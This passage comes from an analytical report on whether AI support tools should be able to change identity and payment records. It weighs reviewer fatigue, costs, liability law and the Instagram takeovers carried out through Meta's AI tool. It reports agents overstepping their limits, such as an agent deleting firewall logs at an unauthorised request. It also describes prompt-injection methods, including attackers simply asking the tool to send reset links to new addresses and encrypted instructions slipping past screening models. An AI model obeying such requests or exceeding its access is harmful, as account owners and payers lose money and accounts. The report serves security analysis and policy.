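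An obvious failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but a support reviewer faces much longer runs of correct cases. At two minutes each, a reviewer handles 240 changes in an eight-hour day. If one in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer sees a bad one about once every four working days.

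These studies involve coding agents and personal assistants. Support staff could do better, because a refund is simpler to judge than a program and reviewing may be their whole job. A company can test this by planting known bad requests among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The planted cases also give reviewers something to find. The paper also recommends tracking approvals per hour and time per case, since a reviewer who spends four seconds on a case is probably not reading it.

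*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when a request goes through. A support center that pays reviewers by the number of cases they close would go against the second suggestion.

### When approval erases the gain

Suppose a company has people approve all 10,000 changes that its tool proposes each day, at two minutes each. That takes 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 full-time reviewers with no breaks. To cover seven days a week, the company would need about 58. At 30 dollars an hour, each approval costs 1 dollar.

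For the refund that saves an employee three minutes, approval uses up two-thirds of the $1.50 saving. If a proper review takes three minutes, the whole saving is gone, and the company might as well have the employee submit a draft. At four minutes, the company loses 50 cents per refund. Customers also lose the immediate answer unless reviewers work through the night.

Approval can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Its value per change is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, multiplied by the chance that a change is wrong (p) and the loss if it is (L). If 1 percent of 60-dollar refunds are wrong, the expected loss is 60 cents per refund, so even a perfect reviewer would save less than the 1 dollar that the review costs. If one in a thousand changes of recovery address is wrong and costs 5,000 dollars, the expected loss is 5 dollars per change, and a reviewer has to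 catch at least 20 percent of the errors to cover the cost of the review. The reviewers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study would have caught enough errors to do so, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study.

So a company should send human reviewers only the changes that are expensive and hard to undo, and let code handle the small, reversible ones. If 2 percent of all changes needed review, there would be 200 a day. One reviewer could handle them at two minutes each. Spending ten minutes on each, with a phone call where necessary, would take a little over four reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same case using a model of a reviewer who tires. In that model, asking the reviewer more often can let more harmful actions through.

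Choosing the right cases for human review can matter more than the tool's overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. With 10,000 changes a day and two minutes per review, that difference would occupy four full-time reviewers.

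The choice of rule also affects how many harmful actions a person gets to review. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded sessions, a rule that required approval before every write would have flagged 18 of 29 harmful actions. A rule that also treated web visits as a possible way to leak data would have flagged all 29, while adding only nine requests to the 1,895 in the harmless sessions. These figures don't show whether the person would then have refused the harmful actions.

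## Who bears the loss and what the law requires

When a wrong change gets past every check, the loss can fall on the user, the company that runs the support tool, the vendor that sold it, or a bank. Courts and regulators decide who bears it mostly under laws older than these tools, and the best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that could not change records.

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which excluded applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused his application.

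Moffatt largely won *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost 979.48 at the reduced fare. The airline had to pay the difference of 650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

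Business Law Today points out that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as a small step from earlier law on preprogrammed tools. The ruling also leaves open whether a company could protect itself with a disclaimer. Air Canada said that its contract terms excluded liability but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

A company that limits its tool to answering questions can therefore still owe money for what the tool tells customers. But the ruling is little help to the victim of an account takeover. Moffatt won by showing reasonable reliance on a careless statement. The owner of a stolen Instagram account never spoke to the tool, so they would need a different claim, such as breach of contract or careless security.

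### When software makes the change

No published ruling appears to have decided who pays when a support tool built on a language model makes a wrong change. The closest precedents concern ordinary software. In 1972, a US appeals court ruled that the insurer State Farm had to cover an accident that happened before its computer mistakenly reinstated the policy.

In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled against Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange that had canceled trades caused by a fault in its software. The fault let a customer's program sell at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine canceled the trades the next day. The court held that this broke Quoine's own terms, which made completed trades irreversible. To decide whether the customer had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the customer's programmer knew when writing the program. That test is harder to apply to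 a language model, because nobody programmed the particular decision. A company that wants to be able to take back a mistaken credit should therefore reserve that right in its terms.

Whether the company can pass its loss to the tool's vendor depends mainly on their contract. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a company that pays 100,000 dollars a year for a tool and loses 2 million through a flaw in it would bear at least 95 percent of the loss. The Clorox suit is a similar dispute over a human help desk.

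### A changed payee in the United States

Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. Suppose a thief tricks a bank's support tool into adding a payee and then sends $5,000 from a customer's account. This transfer is unauthorized, so the bank bears most or all of the loss if the customer reports it in time.

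If the thief used a lost or stolen card or code, a customer who reports the loss within two business days of learning of it owes at most 50 dollars. After two business days, the limit rises to 500 dollars. A customer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft can also owe for transfers made after those 60 days that a prompt report would have stopped. The customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, and if it needs longer, it must usually credit the disputed money to the customer in the meantime.

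A court might instead treat the transfer as the bank's own act, because the bank's tool helped make it. That would not shift the loss to the customer, because under the official commentary on Regulation E, consumers are not liable for wrong transfers that a bank's employee starts.

The rule fits less well if the thief gets the tool to replace the account number of an existing payee, such as the customer's landlord. When the customer next pays rent, the money goes to the thief. The customer started this transfer, so it is not clearly unauthorized. The customer could argue that the bank made an error by sending the money to an account they had not chosen, but the result is hard to predict.

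Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. If a thief gets an employer's support tool to change a worker's direct deposit to the thief's account, the employer will usually still owe the worker the wages. The employer can rarely recover the money from its bank, because the employer itself ordered the payment.

### Strong customer authentication in the European Union

EU law regulates how records are changed as well as who bears the loss. Banks and other payment providers must generally require strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of payment fraud. The customer must then give at least two independent proofs of different kinds, chosen from something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the resulting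 code must be tied to the amount and the payee, so it stops working if either changes.

Customers can also keep a list of trusted payees and pay them without repeating the procedure. Adding someone to that list requires strong authentication, because a thief who got onto it could receive payments with fewer checks. A bank therefore breaks the law if it lets a model add a trusted payee just because the customer sounded convincing or knew a date of birth. The model may start the change, as long as code obtains the two proofs. If the bank skips required authentication, it must bear the loss from an unauthorized payment unless the customer acted fraudulently.

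These rules come from a 2015 directive that the EU is about to replace. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament provisionally plans to vote on the new Payment Services Regulation on December 14, 2026. Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029. A bank would have to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it had objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says the regulation also clarifies when strong authentication is necessary.

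The regulation would add a refund for consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. Consumers would have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the bank would have to prove any gross negligence by the consumer, and the fraudster must have used a communication channel attributed to the bank. A court might have to decide whether the refund applies when an attacker gets a bank's real support tool to send a customer to a fake page. The refund would not cover investment or romance scams.

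A name check, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account, offers some protection against a changed account number. Banks in the euro area have had to offer one on euro transfers since October 2025, and the new regulation would extend this requirement to all credit transfers. If a thief replaced a landlord's account number but not the name, the payer should get a warning. The table shows who would usually bear the loss in each case.

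| Payee change by a deceived tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's tool adds a thief as payee, and the thief sends a customer's money | The bank, if the customer reports in time | The bank, if it skipped strong authentication and the customer was honest |
| A bank's tool replaces the landlord's account number, and the customer pays the rent | Unclear | The bank, if it failed to check the name; otherwise unclear |
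| An employer's tool replaces a worker's account number, and payroll pays the thief | The employer | The employer |

### What the card standard covers

Companies that handle payment cards must also follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card networks impose through contracts. It requires companies to limit access to card data to people and programs that need it for their work, and to give software accounts the least privilege necessary. Companies must also verify a user's identity before changing that user's password or second factor. This rule covers the accounts of employees and contractors, not cardholders, so it would apply to an internal help desk that resets the login of someone who works with card data.

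If a customer types a card number into a support chat, the chat software and its logs may have to meet the standard too. Companies often avoid this by having the customer enter the number on a form that the payment processor runs. The standard is meant to prevent the kind of access seen with Tenable's booking agent, which gave out other customers' card details.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, would give little protection against a changed payee. A bank account number isn't card data, and the standard doesn't require companies to check that money is going to the right person. A company that breaks the standard may have to pay penalties to its bank or the card networks, but the standard gives the victim no right to compensation.

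### Security duties and breach notices

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. A password reset that a stranger can redirect is hard to reconcile with that duty, whether the mistake is in the model or in other code. A company must tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. The dispute over when Meta learned of the Instagram takeovers could affect its deadline for telling the regulator. The deadline would have been June 3 if Meta learned of the breach on May 31, but June 1 if it already knew on May 29.

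Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) recently applied the same duties to paper records. Intruders had entered disused hospitals and filmed medical files that the national health service kept there. The regulator fined the service 300,000 euros for poor security, 300,000 for keeping records too long, 30,000 for notifying the regulator late and 15,000 for failing to tell the people concerned. Large companies can face much higher fines. In December 2024 the same regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, fined Meta 251 million euros over a 2018 flaw that had let attackers into Facebook accounts, including about 3 million in Europe. The fine came six years after the breach and equals about 84 euros per European account.

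Every US state requires notice of some breaches, but the states define them differently. Many laws cover a username or email address together with a password that opens the account, while others focus on data such as Social Security numbers. California and Maine generally set a 30-day limit for telling victims. According to the Maine Attorney General, Meta notified users on June 19, 19 days after it says it discovered the breach. But someone whose account attackers entered on April 17 would have waited 63 days for notice. Meta offered the users no identity theft protection.

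### Limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows them or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene.

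Refusing a 60-dollar refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but permanently refusing to restore an account that someone's business depends on may be. Article 22 therefore restricts a tool's refusals more than its mistaken approvals. Adding an employee who approves all of the tool's decisions may not satisfy the article. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender relied heavily on it.

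### After the Instagram takeovers

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a penalty or formal inquiry over the takeovers, and no lawsuit about them appears to be public. Class Action U, a marketing site for class actions, invites victims to come forward but lists no case.

An older lawsuit suggests what they might face. After hackers took over their Facebook accounts, users sued Meta for failing to protect the accounts and to help them afterward. They said they had lost years of photos and posts and could not even get the accounts deleted (Swift, 2026, *US judge rejects Meta defense on hacked Facebook accounts but dismisses claims*). On January 26, 2026, Judge William Orrick dismissed the claims but let the users try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) explains that they had not identified a promise in Meta's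 terms that the company broke.

MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026) reports that Orrick also rejected Meta's argument that its terms definitively ruled out the claims. The users filed a new complaint. MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026) reports that Meta asked the judge in April to dismiss that too, arguing that its terms don't guarantee access to an account. If that argument succeeds, users who lose accounts through a support tool will find it hard to sue for breach of contract, though they could still argue that Meta's own tool caused the loss.

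### The right to reach a person

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Some victims of the Instagram takeovers said they couldn't find one. The Act doesn't require that the person who answers be able to restore an account, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

Since June 2026, EU consumers who buy financial services online have had a right to ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot, though this right applies mainly before they sign a contract. Spain adopted a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies and essential services ask for a human agent, and gave companies a year to adapt. The United States has no general federal right to ask for a person.

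These rights help a wrongly refused customer if the employee can see the evidence and change the result. They don't prevent wrong approvals, because a thief who has just obtained a reset link has no reason to ask for human review.

### Does any law forbid write access?

No law in the United States or the EU appears to forbid AI support tools from changing identity or payment records. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not on ordinary refunds and password resets. The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents, from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries, is not legally binding. The strong authentication rules come closest to a ban, but they only prohibit a payment provider from letting the model decide who the customer is.

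Technical standards are at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked what should count as strong authentication for an agent, how companies should issue, update and revoke its keys, and whether its identity should be permanent or last only for one task. It also invited comments on auditing and non-repudiation, which means keeping records good enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it later.

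Such records would matter in a dispute over who pays. A log that records only "support tool changed payee" doesn't show whose request the tool was carrying out or what proof of identity that person gave. AppOmni found that ServiceNow's conversation logs didn't show whether a user was an administrator or an impostor.

Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses and that a project to demonstrate possible solutions is still only planned. According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has published a summary of the comments and will review further feedback as it arrives. NIST has asked questions about agent identity but has not yet given companies a finished standard to follow.

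### Whether liability is enough

A company has good reason to restrict changes that cost it money directly. An employer that pays wages to a thief usually has to pay the employee again, and a bank has to refund a stolen transfer. But with changes to user accounts, the company may save labor while users bear most of the loss.

The break-even error rate depends on whose losses the company counts. With a saving of 5 dollars and a loss of 5,000, the break-even rule allowed a tool to change recovery addresses only if fewer than 0.1 percent of the changes were wrong. But the company might pay only 100 dollars of that loss, in staff time and notices, while the user bears the other 4,900. If the company counted only its own costs, it would accept an error rate of up to 5 percent, which is 50 times too high.

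California's privacy law reduces this gap by letting residents claim up to $799 each, without proving a loss, when poor security exposes certain data. It is unclear whether the law covers a password that the attacker set. Even if all 20,225 people in Meta's count lived in California and won the maximum, Meta would owe about $16 million, or roughly three-quarters of an hour of revenue at its 2025 rate of about $200 billion a year.

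Meta's response so far is consistent with weak liability, but it doesn't prove that weak liability was the cause. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report that Meta paused only the Instagram recovery tool and continued its other AI support projects. The report puts the number of affected accounts at about 34,000, well above the 20,225 people in Meta's notice. In September, Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reported that Meta planned to bring similar AI support to more countries. A company that had fixed the faulty check might reasonably continue and expand its AI support even if it had to pay every victim.

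Companies also have reasons beyond court enforcement to be careful. Meta had to investigate, secure thousands of accounts and answer to state officials, and the press coverage embarrassed it in front of advertisers and users. But these consequences depend on who the victims are. The theft of the Obama White House account made headlines, while a shop owner who loses an account may get no attention.

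Making companies pay for every takeover could lead them to lock out rightful owners. A company that owed 5,000 dollars whenever it let in a thief, but nothing when it turned away an owner, could save money by refusing everyone who had lost their usual proof of identity. Owners who are locked out already go uncompensated, as Amy Friend did for the weeks she was without her Instagram account.

Payment law usually requires a bank to credit the disputed money if its investigation runs long, which avoids part of this problem. A social network can't safely give two people the same account while it investigates, but a law could require it to freeze the account, keep the old recovery address on record and have a person decide the dispute within a fixed time.

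## The argument for no write access, premise by premise

Laws that make companies pay for wrong changes still allow them to give AI support tools write access. Some security experts think companies should withhold it, at least for changes that could cause someone to lose an account. Their published statements are mostly short, but together they form a serious argument against write access.

### Schneier on trusting chatbots

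A few days after the Instagram takeovers became public, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier discussed them in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026). He accepted that Meta had probably blocked the tactic used, but thought there were many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class". He concluded that chatbots were "not trustworthy enough for this application".

Schneier's verdict was about account recovery, so it doesn't cover refunds. He had made a broader claim a year earlier in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), which described an attack that got an AI system to search a user's Google Drive for secret keys and send them to an outside server. He wrote that no existing AI agent was secure against such attacks, and that people should think hard before deploying any.

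*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), an essay in IEEE Spectrum, gives his reasons at greater length. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse, drawing on instinct, experience of whom to trust, and training about when to call a manager. People also tend to stop when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models lack this reflex, and that developers have trained them to please users and to answer rather than admit doubt.

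Even so, the essay does not rule out AI at the drive-through window. In its view, a designer can give an agent only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. It recommends that a restaurant choose fast and secure, with a model that handles food orders and passes everything else to a manager. Because an order creates a record and a charge, the essay in effect accepts some write access for a narrow enough tool.

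### The Five Eyes guidance

The most official support for refusing write access comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five cybersecurity agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on May 1, a month before the Instagram takeovers became public.

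The agencies tell organizations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Agentic AI means systems that can act through tools without a person directing each step. This includes support tools with write access.

In one of their invented scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor program connected to the agent and gains the agent's powers. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs show only a trusted agent at work, which delays discovery.

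In another scenario, a support desk agent sorts customers' requests and looks up their accounts. The company connects a scheduling program from another vendor without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker breaks into that program. The agent keeps relying on earlier permission checks, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then reaches neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

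In both scenarios, the attacker starts by breaking into connected software, and the harm spreads because the company granted too much access and checked it too rarely. The support agent's stated job was only to look things up, so a company could suffer the same attack while believing that its tool just reads records.

The agencies also describe several agents that jointly approve payments or update records. When something goes wrong, the company can't tell which agent caused the mistake, because each made only part of the decision and the logs are scattered.

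To prevent such failures, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, with keys that expire when the job ends. Software should check authorization on every request. Agents with different functions should run in separate environments, and no agent should be able to raise its own privileges or edit its logs. Companies should test their agents by attacking them before launch, monitor them afterward and keep a way to roll back to a safe version.

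The agencies want companies to base the approval an action needs on its likely impact and whether it can be reversed. Several AI agents should agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve one with high stakes. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the limit to low-risk tasks. A company that obeyed the limit would never let an agent take a high-stakes action, so it would need no procedure for approving one. The agencies also recommend introducing agents in phases, with access and autonomy increasing over time. In their conclusion, they tell organizations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that organizations may later assign riskier ones. CISA's announcement repeats the warning against broad access to sensitive systems but omits the low-risk limit.

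The limit may be temporary, since the agencies urge caution until security practices and standards mature. Or the agencies may judge a task's risk after the company has added its controls. A refund capped at 100 dollars could then qualify, while a new recovery address probably would not. But someone who reads "non-sensitive" strictly could say that payment records are always sensitive, whatever the cap. The agencies give no test for deciding, so both sides can cite them.

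### Five premises

A complete argument for refusing write access needs five premises:

1. Anyone who can send the tool a message can try to persuade it to make a change.
2. No defense can block every persuasive message.
3. Wrong changes to identity and payment records do grave harm.
4. Safeguards outside the model don't reduce that harm enough.
5. A company can get most of the benefit by other means.

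If all five premises hold for a particular change, the company should keep that change at level 3 or below, where an employee makes it. The premises may hold for some changes and not others.

### Anyone can try to persuade the tool

This is clearly true of a public chat window, but it is also true inside a company, as another of the agencies' scenarios illustrates. An employee outside the IT group asks an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes evidence that the employee had no right to delete.

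But strangers can try to persuade people too. Schneier (2026) discussed a case study of luxury hotels, where attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox. They then got fraudulent refunds approved by copying genuine requests they found there. Schneier pointed out that hotel staff have to open strangers' emails to do their job, and that a culture of putting guests first punishes anyone who hesitates.

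Schneier and Raghavan reply that current models are far more gullible than people and fall for flattery or false urgency that wouldn't fool a child. But they also describe a man who phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and convinced managers to strip-search employees. Without a fair test comparing staff with AI tools, the premise is a reason to protect every support desk. To make a case against AI tools in particular, an opponent has to show that persuasion is harder to stop when the listener is a model.

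### Can anyone block persuasion?

There is good evidence that prompt injection is hard to stop from inside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from each failure and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defenses, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret the researchers had planted.

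A second model that screens messages has the same difficulty. One reason, which Clive Robinson explained in a reader comment on Schneier's June post, is that an attacker can encrypt an instruction so that the tool's model can decode it but the screening model can't.

Sometimes even a clear message gives no sign of whether it is honest. *AI agents cannot be trusted*, a forum post that argues for general refusal, quotes the example of an email asking an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. The agent should confirm if the story is true, but an attacker could have written the same email, and the agent has no evidence to tell which is the case.

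The premise requires only that some attacks get through, so supporters of write access can't refute it just by showing that newer models resist far more attacks. Schneier and Raghavan do concede that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them.

It is more effective for a company to let the message through and block the change. Willison (2026) wrote that the Instagram attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, since the attackers simply asked. Code that sends reset links only to the address on file would have defeated that request in any wording, encrypted or not, because it checks the address and doesn't use the conversation. Schneier was right that nobody can block persuasion as a class, but a company can still prevent specific results, such as reset links going to unknown addresses.

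The defense test supports this distinction. The only defense that worked was ordinary code that checked the model's replies before users saw them, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The researchers tested leaks, not changes to records. Code can look for a secret because the company knows what the secret is, but it can't look up whether a lamp arrived broken. Persuasion therefore remains dangerous wherever the model has to judge whether a customer's story is true.

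### Is the harm always grave?

Changing a recovery address can be dangerous, but a wrongly paid 60-dollar refund costs only 60 dollars. The premise treats all changes as equally dangerous. If they were, the agencies' advice to sort actions by impact and reversibility would be pointless.

An opponent can reply that small losses add up when a tool repeats them. Suppose a shop's tool pays 200 honest refunds a day, averaging 60 dollars each, and saves the shop 1.50 dollars per refund, for a total of 300 dollars a day. The shop sets a daily limit of 15,000 dollars to leave room for busy days. If dishonest customers used up the whole limit in one day, the shop would lose as much as the tool saves in 50 days.

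That is a real cost, but it has a known maximum, which the shop can lower by adjusting the limit. The fraud would also be hard to carry out, because each refund goes back to the card that paid, so the dishonest customers would need 250 genuine orders to claim against. By contrast, if the tool accepts a new address from anyone, a thief needs only the usernames to take over 250 accounts.

A company can't cap the harm to an account owner in the same way. It can limit how many recovery addresses its tool replaces in a day, but each person who loses an account within that limit still loses the whole account.

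### Are outside safeguards enough?

Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, told Reuters after the Instagram takeovers that the concern was whether adequate safeguards existed around what the AI could do, not necessarily AI itself. An opponent of write access can agree with him and add that companies won't build adequate safeguards reliably enough.

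The Instagram case supports the opponent, since Meta meant to check the address but had no working check. The agencies also think gaps in current methods for evaluating agents make it nearly impossible to confirm that a system is secure. The danger grows with the number of functions a tool has. If, for illustration, each function has a 99 percent chance of having all the checks it needs, a tool with three functions has about a 3 percent chance of at least one gap, and a tool with 20 has about an 18 percent chance. A company might therefore reasonably trust a tool that does two things and distrust one that does everything.

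Supporters can point to designs that don't require developers to think of every check. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Ayende, in *AI Agents Security*, likewise prefers an "on-behalf-of" design to trying to control the model's behavior. If a logged-in customer deceives a tool built this way, it can do nothing that the customer couldn't already do.

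If applied strictly, though, this rule gives opponents of write access much of what they want. A locked-out customer has no privileges, so the tool could only start the recovery procedure. A supplier who emails an invoice has no right to edit the company's list of payees, so a tool that has read the email couldn't edit the list either. Even a logged-in customer can only request a refund, so something other than the model would have to grant it.

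Opponents also reply that an auditor can more easily confirm that a tool has no write access than that every check on its access is correct. Meta presumably believed that its check worked. But whatever software makes the change instead also needs checks, as GitLab's faulty reset form showed, so refusing the tool write access only reduces the number of places where a company can make the mistake.

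How much denying write access would help depends on how often companies leave out a necessary check, and nobody seems to have measured that. Breaches reveal some of the companies that failed, but not how many built the same kind of tool correctly.

### Do other means give most of the benefit?

The agencies advise organizations to consider the full range of options for a repetitive task before choosing an agent, including reducing the task or dropping it. For example, a shop that never inspects broken lamps worth less than 60 dollars could stop reviewing those claims and pay each one once, automatically, through its web form, without using a model.

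The premise is fairly convincing for companies that already give employees an AI assistant and customers a good form. It is weaker for people on the phone and for requests that no form covers.

The premise is weakest where no other means exist. According to Reuters, Meta introduced its assistant because users who lost their accounts or received unfair penalties had no human support. 404 Media quotes Meta's slogan for it, "Solutions, not just suggestions". A person could have done the job more safely, but that didn't help Meta's users in 2025, because they couldn't reach one.

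An opponent can answer that Meta chose not to hire those people. Jane Wong, the former Meta employee who lost an Instagram account, told Reuters that reinstating it took only 5 to 10 minutes. If the same were possible for everyone, 10,000 recoveries at 10 minutes each would take 1,667 hours, or about $50,000 at $30 an hour. But Wong is a well-known researcher whose case was in the news, and ordinary owners may be much harder to identify. Whether the benefit is available by other means therefore depends partly on what the company is willing to pay for.

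### Write access, or only the power to ask?

Someone who trusts server-side checks may argue that a model behind them has no write access, because the model only submits requests and code approves or rejects them. Meta made a similar distinction when it blamed separate code, not the tool, in a notice quoted in *this week in security*.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* draws a distinction that is useful in this dispute. A program's permission is what it may do directly, while its authority is every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. Suppose Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without permission. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

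The same distinction applies to changes. In *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of these terms, Alan Karp describes a program that is allowed to call a service but not to access a database. If the service updates the database in response to the call, the program has the authority to make that update.

Write access is the ability to cause a change, so it depends on what the model has the authority to do. A model that can issue a 60 dollar refund by calling a function has write access, even though it never edits the payment records directly and the code could have refused the request. Telling customers that the model has no write access would be misleading.

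A practical test is to imagine that an attacker chooses everything the model sends and ask whether a record could change without any person deciding to change it. With the capped refund function, the attacker could trigger refunds up to the cap. If the model can only open a recovery page, the record changes only after the customer has proved who they are and typed the new address there, so the company can accurately say that the model can only request changes.

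Miller and Shapiro also describe two ways to estimate a program's authority. An analyst can look only at which programs can reach which others and assume the worst about how they all behave. By this estimate, a model that can call the refund program might cause anything the refund program can do. Or the analyst can consider what the code between the model and the refund program does, which lowers the estimate to a single 60-dollar refund to the card used for the payment.

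People who oppose write access tend to reason in the first way, and people who favor it in the second. The first is safer, but Miller and Shapiro argue that relying on it led researchers to declare some workable protections impossible. The second is more accurate only if the analyst is right about the code. Karp adds that a program's authority changes whenever the service it calls behaves differently, even if the program's permission stays the same. An engineer who updates the refund program can therefore give the model new powers without changing the model, and a company that reviewed only the AI tool would miss the change.

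The distinction between permission and authority also complicates the case for refusing write access. A tool that drafts changes for an employee to submit has no permission to change the records itself. But if the employee submits every draft without reading it, whoever controls the drafts has authority over the records. A company that bans write access but rewards staff for clearing drafts quickly therefore keeps much of the risk.

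### Four positions and three requests

People who disagree about write access mostly hold one of four positions. The first is to refuse it for every identity and payment change. The forum post on untrustworthy agents suggests this position, as does a strict reading of the Five Eyes limit. Schneier's 2025 warning comes close, but he asked people to think before deploying agents and didn't rule them out.

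A narrower position is to refuse write access only for recovery details and payees. Schneier's statement about Instagram fits this position because he was discussing account recovery. A looser reading of the Five Eyes limit also fits it.

A third group would allow bounded access to everything, with code or people limiting each change. Steinhauer's concern about safeguards is consistent with this view. The Next Web also argued that the lesson of the takeovers was that a chatbot can't shortcut authentication, not that AI should be kept away from sensitive account operations. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends that agents hand high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to people, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Meta's Rule of Two permits even risky combinations of powers under reliable supervision.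 Meta currently prefers ordinary software and human approval for this supervision, but plans to study whether other AI agents could provide it.

Willison's position is less clear. He told companies not to let a support bot carry out "one-shot account takeovers", which leaves open whether it may take part in a recovery with several independent steps. His advice on coding agents suggests he would rather confine a tool than abandon it. In August 2026, he agreed with another researcher that, where an attack is possible, the only safe way to run such agents is in a closed environment with limited network access and no valuable keys.

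The last position is to give the tool the same access as human staff. None of these experts argues for it, but some products come close. Sacra, a market research firm, describes Sierra's agents as processing refunds and collecting card and bank payments without human intervention. That description doesn't include any limits Sierra's customers may set.

The table applies each position to three requests: one from a logged-in customer with a broken 60-dollar lamp, one from an account owner who has lost both their password and access to their email, and one from someone who wants to add a payee.

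| Position | Small refund | Locked-out owner | New payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write access | The tool drafts it; an employee pays | The tool explains what proof to bring; a recovery page or an employee decides | The tool opens the payee form; the customer fills it in |
| None for recovery details and payees | The tool pays, within a cap | Same as above | Same as above |
| Bounded access for all changes | The tool pays, within a cap | The tool starts recovery; code restores access if the proof is sufficient | The tool enters the payee; code demands two proofs of identity and delays the first payment |
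| Same access as staff | The tool judges the claim and any exception | The tool may restore access if the story convinces it | The tool may add the payee if the request convinces it |

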